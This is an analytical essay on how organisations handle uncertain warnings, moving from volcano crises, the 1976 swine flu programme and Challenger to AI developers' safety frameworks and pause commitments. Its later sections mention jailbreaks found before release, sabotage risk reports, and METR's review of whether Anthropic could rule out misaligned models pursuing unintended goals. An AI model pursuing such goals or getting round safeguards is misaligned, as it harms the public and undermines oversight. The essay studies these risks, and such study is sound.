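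Nine years earlier, Tomblin had advised French officials in a crisis with the opposite outcome, at La Soufrière, a volcano on the island of Guadeloupe. The volcano normally produced about 15 earthquakes a month. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* records 296 in a swarm from mid-November to the end of December 1975. At the start of the swarm, Michel Feuillard of the local volcano observatory warned the prefect, the French government's representative, that the unrest could lead to an eruption. Beauducel (2008) reports that work on an emergency plan began that year, and that in April 1976 the French president demanded "zero fatality".

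In the cost-loss rule, refusing to accept a single death means treating the loss L as infinite, which lowers the action threshold C/L to zero. Any credible chance of a deadly eruption then justifies evacuation. Officials also had a precedent on nearby Martinique, another French island. *Case of Guadeloupe* (1976) reports that the authorities there hesitated in 1902 and a volcano destroyed the main city.

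La Soufrière, in Guadeloupe, exploded on July 8, 1976, and 25,000 people left of their own accord for a few days. The government sent a team of six, led by the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff, from July 13 to 24 (Tazieff, *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière*, 1976). Tazieff announced that there was no risk at all to the population and left the island. Earthquakes kept increasing until August. Robert Brousse, another French volcanologist, arrived on August 13, and he and Tomblin advised the authorities to evacuate. On August 15, 72,000 people fled their homes (De Vanssay, *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe*, 1979).

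The scientists were arguing about whether magma was rising. An explosion driven only by steam threatens people near the summit, while magma that reaches the surface can destroy towns. No magma reached the surface. According to SwissEduc's *Guadeloupe and Martinique*, more than 60,000 people stayed away until mid-December. If they all stayed away throughout, that comes to over 7 million days away from home. Many people later thought the evacuation unnecessary or exaggerated, though scientists on the island disagree.

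Tazieff predicted the outcome correctly, but that doesn't show there was no risk. If the chance of a deadly eruption had been 25%, the figure INGEOMINAS gave for Ruiz, a forecaster who promised safety would have been right three times out of four. The alarm may not have been false, either. *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) called the episode a "still-born magmatic eruption", which would make it a close call.

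*Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest* points out that scientists are not responsible for ordering evacuations. The prefect was, but he could not judge the earthquakes himself and his experts contradicted each other. The president was demanding no deaths, so following the more worried experts was safer for the prefect as well as for the residents. Armero's mayor had no such instruction from above, and Congress was complaining about too much alarm.

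### A vaccine for a pandemic that did not come

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of swine flu, similar to the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, government scientists took the twelve cases so seriously partly because new strains had tended to appear at low levels late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. The strain also fitted some scientists' theory that major epidemics came every 11 years, and others' theory that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years.

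The theories rested on very little data. The 11-year rule was based on just two intervals, between the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968. All three theories drew on the same short history of flu, so their agreement could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended that the federal government buy enough vaccine for all 200 million Americans and let the states plan how to give it. He estimated the cost at $135 million. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion, and had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 people. If vaccination prevented half of such a loss, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a pandemic was above about 4% to 7%, so Sencer could recommend the programme without thinking a pandemic likely.

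One of the CDC's outside advisers suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have separated the decision to make the vaccine, which risked only money, from the decision to put a foreign substance into 200 million people. The minutes show no real discussion of the idea. Sencer and a few others reportedly considered it during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had reached people before the main outbreaks.

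President Ford met leading flu experts on March 24, and they voted unanimously to go ahead. Many of them felt he had already decided. Ford later said that he "would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". The unanimous vote was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the question had reached Ford without the adviser's doubts.

Evidence against the alarm soon followed. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study on monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Sencer said that officials reconsidered the programme three times, but they suspended it only in December. By then, doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with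 fewer than one in a million others. For the 40 million people vaccinated, that implies 200 to 400 cases, compared with fewer than 40 expected without the vaccine. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

Federal, state and local agencies had spent about $124 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost the government another $100 million. Counting these costs, vaccination would have been worthwhile only if the chance of a pandemic was above about 6% to 11%. Hansen and Tickner think it is not obvious, even in hindsight, that the decision was wrong. That seems fair for the decision to make the vaccine, but the decision to keep giving it is harder to defend, because the evidence had changed and the vaccine was already available.

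Ford's role may have made it harder to change course. In *Reflections*, a chapter of their book on the affair, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg treat it as obvious that the president should not have been publicly leading the programme. They also discuss how to build reviews into a programme from the start. If officials had set out in March what they would do if no new cases appeared by September, they could have stopped without admitting a mistake.

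The false alarm also complicated the next decision. Joseph Califano became secretary of health in early 1977. In his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), he recalls that within two weeks he had to decide whether to release flu vaccine that officials had withheld because of Guillain-Barré syndrome. People at high risk from ordinary flu might have needed that vaccine. A developer could face a similar problem if one faulty safeguard made executives reluctant to use others.

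### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Two booster rockets helped lift the space shuttle, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed their joints against hot gas. After some flights, engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found that the seals had not worked as designed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they would work out what had gone wrong and fix it, for instance by adding heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

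The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which departures from an organisation's own standards gradually become normal practice. It begins when something happens that the design did not allow for. Engineers study the problem, explain it and judge the next flight safe enough. If that flight returns, their judgement looks sound and becomes the standard for the next problem. Damage that would have alarmed everyone before the first flight can then look ordinary after the twentieth, although nobody decided to accept that much.

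Participants in the near-miss experiments also felt safer after a lucky escape. At NASA, however, officials relied on that reassurance in their decisions, so it affected even people who had not been involved in the earlier flights. As with the shuttle's heat tiles, a record of safe returns was weak evidence of safety. Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the shuttle programme. Even if the seals had had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe returns. Those returns were even weaker evidence that a launch in unusual cold would be safe.

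On January 27, 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a record cold night. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that he heard the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) and worried that the O-rings would not work properly. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes that evening's telephone conference among 34 people in three places. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had written a memo about the seals within the previous year. After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

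SmartBrief's *Normalization of deviance* reports that NASA pressed Thiokol for data to prove Boisjoly's concern. NASA normally expected contractors to prove the opposite, that a launch was safe. The difference matters most when evidence is poor. Suppose the data left a 20% chance that the seals would fail. The launch would go ahead if engineers had to prove that failure was more likely than not, but it would be delayed if managers had to prove that the risk was below 1%.

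The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had too little data to persuade the managers, and almost everyone agreed that their analysis was flawed. Some engineers did not oppose the launch, but only those who did were called to testify afterwards. Before earlier launches, Thiokol's engineers had repeatedly recommended accepting the risk and flying. NASA managers could therefore see flying as the normal choice, which needed no defence, and the advice against launching as a departure from it.

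According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the official investigation and the press concluded that managers under pressure over schedules and budgets knowingly overrode the engineers. Vaughan, in her book of the same title, argues that the decision was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. The timetable gives her some support. The shuttle could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40°F to 50°F. If managers had believed that the morning launch was unsafe, they could easily have waited a few hours, although the engineers might have objected to the afternoon temperature too.

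This doesn't rule out commercial or political pressure. Each time NASA accepted the seals' condition, it avoided a delay, so pressure could have made the reassuring explanation attractive long before that evening. But the two accounts imply different remedies, because penalties can deter a manager who knowingly risks other people's lives but not one who sincerely believes the risk is small.

AI developers could normalise deviance in a similar way. Suppose a developer's policy calls for safeguards that nobody can get around, and testers find a jailbreak before a release. The developer patches it, releases the model and hears of no harm. If this keeps happening, a new jailbreak may seem routine by the fifth release. The testers could counter this by comparing each result with the original policy as well as with the previous model, so that executives can see how far the standard has moved.

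### The incubation period

A decade before Challenger, the British sociologist Barry Turner examined the public inquiries into three disasters and described how disasters build up over years (*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, 1976). The article *Barry Turner* sets out the stages he proposed. At first, people share beliefs about which hazards matter and follow rules that fit those beliefs. During the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs pile up, but people overlook or misunderstand them. Then something happens that nobody can ignore. After the disaster, an inquiry makes sense of the earlier events, and people change their beliefs and rules.

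Turner found several common causes of a long incubation. Institutions held rigid beliefs, they neglected complaints from outsiders, and a more obvious problem, which he called a decoy, distracted people from the real one.

At Armero, the ash distracted people from the danger of a mudflow. Public brochures advised them to clear ash from their roofs and cover their noses and mouths with a wet handkerchief, and on the day of the disaster they were told to stay indoors. This advice was sensible for ash but dangerous in a mudflow. When the ash stopped falling, many people thought the danger had passed. The brochures also told people to leave the riverbanks if there was a mudflow, but the investigators could not establish how many residents had seen the brochures.

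Ruiz fits the rest of Turner's account less well, because people did notice the warning signs. Geologists recorded the earthquakes, worked out what they could mean and mapped the consequences. The incubation continued only among the people with the power to act. NASA's engineers also noticed the trouble with the O-rings and wrote about it, but they missed how far their standard had shifted over many small decisions. It is therefore more useful to ask whether knowledge of a danger had changed what decision-makers believed than whether anyone in the organisation had that knowledge.

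The swine flu programme shows that fixed beliefs can also cause a false alarm. Scientists gave too much weight to the twelve sick soldiers at Fort Dix because the cases matched what they already believed about flu. Turner could not have found this pattern because he studied only disasters that had occurred.

The starting date of an incubation period is also somewhat arbitrary, as a discussion on the crisis management blog ccrm90 points out. Armero's could begin with the first reports from climbers in 1984, the mudflow of 1845 or the founding of a town on old mud. Someone who starts in 1845 rather than 1984 will blame whoever allowed people to build there instead of the officials who moved slowly.

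### How often alarms prove false

Four cases can't show how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, tried to find out for health and environmental regulation. In 2001 it published 14 case studies of early warnings, all about dangers that people had acted on too late. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) included Hansen and Tickner's chapter to fill this gap.

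Hansen and Tickner counted a case as false only if it met two conditions. A regulator had to have taken action against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They searched publications and websites and interviewed experts to find cases that someone had called a false alarm. This produced 88, mostly from a few books and articles. They then compared each case with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or with national reviews and journal articles where there were no international ones. Their list gives these totals:

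| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop regulators from taking justified precautions.

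The share of false alarms depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Of the 32 alarms that Hansen and Tickner judged either real or false, four were false, or one in eight. If all 32 unsettled risks turned out not to exist, the false alarms would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier article on the same 88 cases, Cox (2007) also objected to how the researchers had identified real risks. He argued that they had sometimes treated cautious assumptions as facts, for example by assuming that children swallowed contaminated soil and using this as evidence that dioxin was dangerous.

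Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published their verdict on every case so that others could check it. Critics of regulation had chosen many of the examples, presumably ones they found convincing, yet more than a quarter turned out to be real risks, which also lends Hansen and Tickner some support.

The definition leaves out some alarms that would matter for a cry-wolf effect. No regulator restricted the MMR vaccine, so the claim that it caused autism doesn't count, although vaccination rates in the UK fell. People can lose trust in experts after a scare like this even if no government acted on it. An AI company's public warning would also not count unless it led to regulation.

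The review can't support a comparison between false alarms and misses either. Hansen and Tickner say that false alarms are far rarer, but they did not draw a random sample of regulations or count misses in the same way. A low number of false alarms can also mean that regulators seldom act. Hansen and Tickner note that agencies have reasons to hold back, because an agency that acknowledges a danger has to act on it, may come into conflict with economic interests, and may be accused of creating hysteria. This supports the prediction that people demand more proof when they bear the burden of acting, since the agency faces these consequences while the harm falls on the public.

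Regulators also apply different standards of proof. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 EU laws and court decisions and found no clear rule for how much uncertainty or danger justified precaution. A single count of false alarms therefore combines cases where regulators acted on a faint suspicion with cases where they waited for strong evidence, and it can't show which threshold was better.

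### Hindsight and the cases nobody studies

Warning signs look clearer once people know what followed. Suppose 100 volcanoes showed the same earthquakes as Ruiz. By INGEOMINAS's figure, about 25 of them would have a large eruption. An investigator who studied only those 25 would find earthquakes before every eruption and might wonder how anyone could have ignored such an obvious sign. But an official watching the earthquakes at the time would have known only that the chance of a large eruption was one in four. Similarly, to judge how much Boisjoly's memo should have stood out, one would need to know how many other memos warned of parts that never failed.

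Successful responses receive less attention than disasters. Far fewer people have heard of Ruiz's eruption four years later, when the authorities evacuated people in time and, according to PreventionWeb, nobody died. An evacuation followed by no eruption may become well known, as on Guadeloupe, but as an example of overreaction. A collection of famous cases will therefore overrepresent ignored warnings and expensive false alarms relative to warnings that worked.

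Case histories can't show how often organisations ignore warnings, or how much any one factor matters. Colombia and Guadeloupe differed in wealth, memory of past eruptions, advance planning and what their leaders demanded, and any of these could explain why only one of them evacuated. The cases also can't show whether false alarms weaken later responses, because none of them compares an organisation that had experienced false alarms with a similar one that had not.

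Case histories are better evidence about the order of events and about who could have changed them. Radio calls reached Armero before the mud did, so a lack of warning can't explain all the deaths. NASA had accepted the O-ring problem long before the cold forecast, so pressure on the eve of the launch can't fully explain the Challenger disaster. INGEOMINAS, which mapped the hazard, had no authority to evacuate the town, and the Thiokol engineers who objected to the launch had no authority to stop it. Experiments in which the same person hears the warning and makes the decision can't reveal this kind of failure.

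Records from before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight. INGEOMINAS gave its 25% figure three months before the eruption, and the Global Volcanism Program's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption* collects monthly reports by people who did not know how the crisis would end. Interviews after a disaster can't replace such records, because witnesses know the result and may want to defend their part in it. In an ongoing case, such as the early signals at OpenAI in 2026, the people involved can write down how likely they think harm is and what would change their minds.

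## Written thresholds for action at AI developers

AI developers write their safety frameworks before they know what a test will find, so the frameworks show what the companies considered reasonable while stopping was still hypothetical. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

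### From a test result to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a framework is meant to work. OpenAI first identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then describes an ability that would make that harm more likely. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

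Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests of related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, receives the results, considers how reliable the tests are, and can ask for more research. If the group concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and how well they work. The group then recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

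A developer's duty to act depends on two judgements: whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Test scores are only part of the evidence for each. A rule requiring action at a fixed score would be easier for outsiders to check, but it could tie the developer to an outdated test. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It explained that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

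### Three thresholds compared

The table shows one threshold from each of three companies. The Anthropic column comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, and the Google DeepMind column comes from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025.

| | Anthropic: automated AI research | OpenAI: "Critical" cyber capability | Google DeepMind: cyber uplift |
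|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | A model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
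| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal review bodies |
| What follows | More monitoring and security research, and a risk report with outside review; delay only in two special cases | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards, and an approved argument that they are adequate before general release |
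| Way out | The board can approve a new policy | Leadership can accept the remaining risk, or relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | The company can revise the framework |

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, looks the most measurable because it contains numbers, but Anthropic also has to judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the increase. If AI capabilities would normally grow by a factor of 9 in a year on Anthropic's measure, doubling the pace means growth by a factor of about 81, or two years' progress in one. Under the July revision, the overall trend has to accelerate. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace and AI systems doing research brought it back to normal, that wouldn't count, even though AI doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize",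 and it revised the definition in February, April and July 2026.

OpenAI's threshold has no numbers, so people can disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. OpenAI had to apply it in August 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this on expert assessments as well as test results, and it tightened its monitoring before it was sure. Those who thought the model was below the threshold therefore had to prove it, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to prove the danger. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold.

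The trigger worked better than the plan for what to do next. OpenAI's framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't describe that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out this gap. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still promising an update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, though by then it had paused some training and strengthened its safeguards. It released Astra on September 3, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, describes a framework for the new practices as work in progress.

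OpenAI therefore had to design much of its response after the alarm, when each week of delay was already expensive. A company in that position has a reason to choose a standard it can meet quickly. But OpenAI also had information about the model that it lacked in 2025, so a standard written then might have required the wrong safeguards.

Google DeepMind's trigger depends on harm rather than ability. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability without reaching Google DeepMind's. A trigger based on harm is closer to what the public cares about, but it requires forecasting how people will use the model, and Google DeepMind's definition gives no figure for "severe scale".

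Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy left open whether to set one, and version 3.0 dropped the cyber category. Mythos Preview's cyber capability still led Anthropic to launch its programme to secure critical software. So a developer can respond to a warning without a written threshold, but outsiders then have no earlier promise to judge the response against.

### How the conditions for pausing changed

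In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how an exception to this commitment widened. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

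OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition keeps OpenAI from dropping to that developer's level, but if several companies had such a clause, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

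Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed language implying a pause. Its main argument was that the danger to the public depends on all developers, so if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now treats two other measures as recommendations for the industry, a strong argument that the most capable models will not enable a catastrophe and security that could withstand well-resourced state attackers.

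Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, give a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. A developer's high action threshold in the cost-loss rule creates the same problem, but here the incentive affects how the developer reads the evidence as well as what it decides. Removing the penalty for an alarming conclusion may make Anthropic's risk assessments more honest, though the company will also be freer to ignore them.

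On February 10, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold as its models approached it. Anthropic could reply that it had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable new models, whether or not they reached the threshold.

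Williams and Freund worried most about the loss of the pause commitment, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments or rivals to act. Reporting a high risk while defending the release would have less effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting duties. They thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believed only collective action would work.

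They nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest account of its constraints to a promise it would not keep. In place of the commitment, the company now publishes a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Those benefits are real, but the commitment could still have influenced Anthropic's decisions if breaking it would have been embarrassing, even if outsiders doubted that it would hold.

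Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause. It also commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

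Suppose instead that Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. Anthropic gave a similar situation as its reason for abandoning the old promise. The commitments would also not apply if all three developers had strong safeguards but kept the evidence secret. A conditional promise works only if rivals can observe each other, which is also why hidden progress matters so much in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

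### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. The researchers, at the non-profit SaferAI, derived 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise decisions about them. The researchers published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

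Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the gap was therefore not due to unsolved technical problems. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was largest for governance, at 75% versus 20%. Governance includes naming an executive responsible for risk and involving internal auditors, both of which other industries have done for decades.

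Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to commit in advance to halting development if they could not make their safeguards meet a specified standard. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like a pause, and often did not make clear who could veto a decision. METR had counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a condition existed, while Stelling and colleagues also looked at how much discretion the company kept.

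Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This affects the other steps, because a company that promises to reduce a danger to an "acceptable" level can keep its promise by changing what it accepts. If the company stated a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills thousands, people could at least see when it raised that limit.

The low scores don't prove that the companies behave recklessly, because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. A company could score well by making specific promises and then break them. The scores also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from a framework that Siméon Campos, a co-author, had helped to develop. AI companies might object that aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. Vague wording can also be a rational response to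 the law. California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes a precise promise more credible but also financially riskier.

### A common threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that developers adopt a shared minimum, so that no company could gain an advantage by choosing a weaker trigger. Any company could still set a stricter one. For cyber and biological misuse, they would base the minimum on expected harm. For each way of attacking, expected harm per year is

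E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. The harm added by AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. The result is then multiplied by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for public access through an interface and lower for access restricted to trusted users. It can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

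Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model raises attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million, an increase of $250 million. If the developer restricts access and the release factor falls to 0.2, the increase is only $50 million. The same capability could therefore cross the threshold in a public release but not in a restricted one.

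An attack on a network usually has several stages, all of which must succeed. If there are four stages with a 50% chance each, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 70%, it succeeds about 24% of the time. A modest improvement at every stage can thus almost quadruple the attack's chance of success, and a test of one skill could easily miss this.

The calculation makes its assumptions visible, but many of them are weak. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the success rates, attack volumes and release factors. Their evidence on capability comes from The Last Ones, which doesn't show how often real attacks would succeed. Their baseline estimate of worldwide cyber harm is $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 0.2% increase in the central figure would be $1 billion, the amount of damage California's law uses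 to define a catastrophic risk. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because the law counts damage from a single incident. But an auditor could hardly detect so small a change when the baseline could be wrong by a factor of five.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they were able to propose a threshold, based on the rate of AI progress, that would cover all three companies' wording. The proposal is therefore most useful for now as a way to compare companies' assumptions. A regulator could ask two developers for their estimates of N, P and h and see exactly where they disagree, even if neither could prove its total.

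### Triggers that release money

Humanitarian agencies have more experience with pre-agreed triggers. Donors usually pay for relief once a disaster is visible, by which time people may have sold their animals or stopped eating properly. In anticipatory action, agencies and donors agree beforehand which forecast will trigger funding, how much money will be released and what the agencies will do with it.

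In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding in Bangladesh triggered the release of about $5 million from a United Nations emergency fund before the water peaked. Under the plan, agencies would start preparing when a forecast up to ten days ahead predicted severe flooding, and distribute aid if a more reliable forecast about five days ahead confirmed it. The World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that had received nothing. Three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets. Because the study mainly compared households that received money with households that did not, it is stronger evidence that cash helps than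 that early cash helps more than late cash.

A two-stage trigger would also suit AI developers. A low threshold could require them to start building safeguards, which is fairly inexpensive and useful even if the alarm proves false, and a higher one could require them to delay a release. OpenAI's framework has a version of the first stage, a promise to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

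Triggers can also fail because they measure the wrong thing. Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. Drought left more than six million people in need of food, but the insurer's model estimated that only about 20,000 were affected, so the policy paid nothing. ActionAid's *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017) reports that the model was based on a slower-growing maize than most farmers were planting. The insurer eventually used its discretion to override the result and paid about $8 million, but the payment came months after the government had declared an emergency, and the purpose of the trigger was to make payment fast.

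The World Bank's pandemic bonds had the opposite problem: their conditions were measurable but too strict. If an outbreak met several tests, investors' money would go to poor countries. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020 without triggering the bonds, because too few people died in a second country. In *Pandemic bonds* (2019), the economist Olga Jonas criticised the bonds for paying only once an outbreak had grown large. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

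The bonds were better designed than the developers' frameworks in one respect. Investors had a financial interest in the trigger not being met, so an outside modelling firm checked whether the conditions had been met. At an AI developer, the executives who would have to accept the delay also decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Stock exchanges address the problem of rivals by applying one rule to everyone. When the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes, as they did four times in March 2020. No trader loses business to a competitor who carries on. A shared threshold for AI would need a similar authority to enforce it before it could remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment. It would also need a much clearer signal than "many hardened systems", because few people can test an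 unreleased model, whereas anyone can check a share index.

### Outside checks

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on continued work with similar companies. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish criticism of it, but they cannot publish confidential information.

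In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of such a report that covered misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

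As long as the danger is only plausible, Anthropic's policy accepts an argument based on a model's limited ability, but that argument weakens as models become more capable. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little reassurance about their successors. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would probably have been too reassured.

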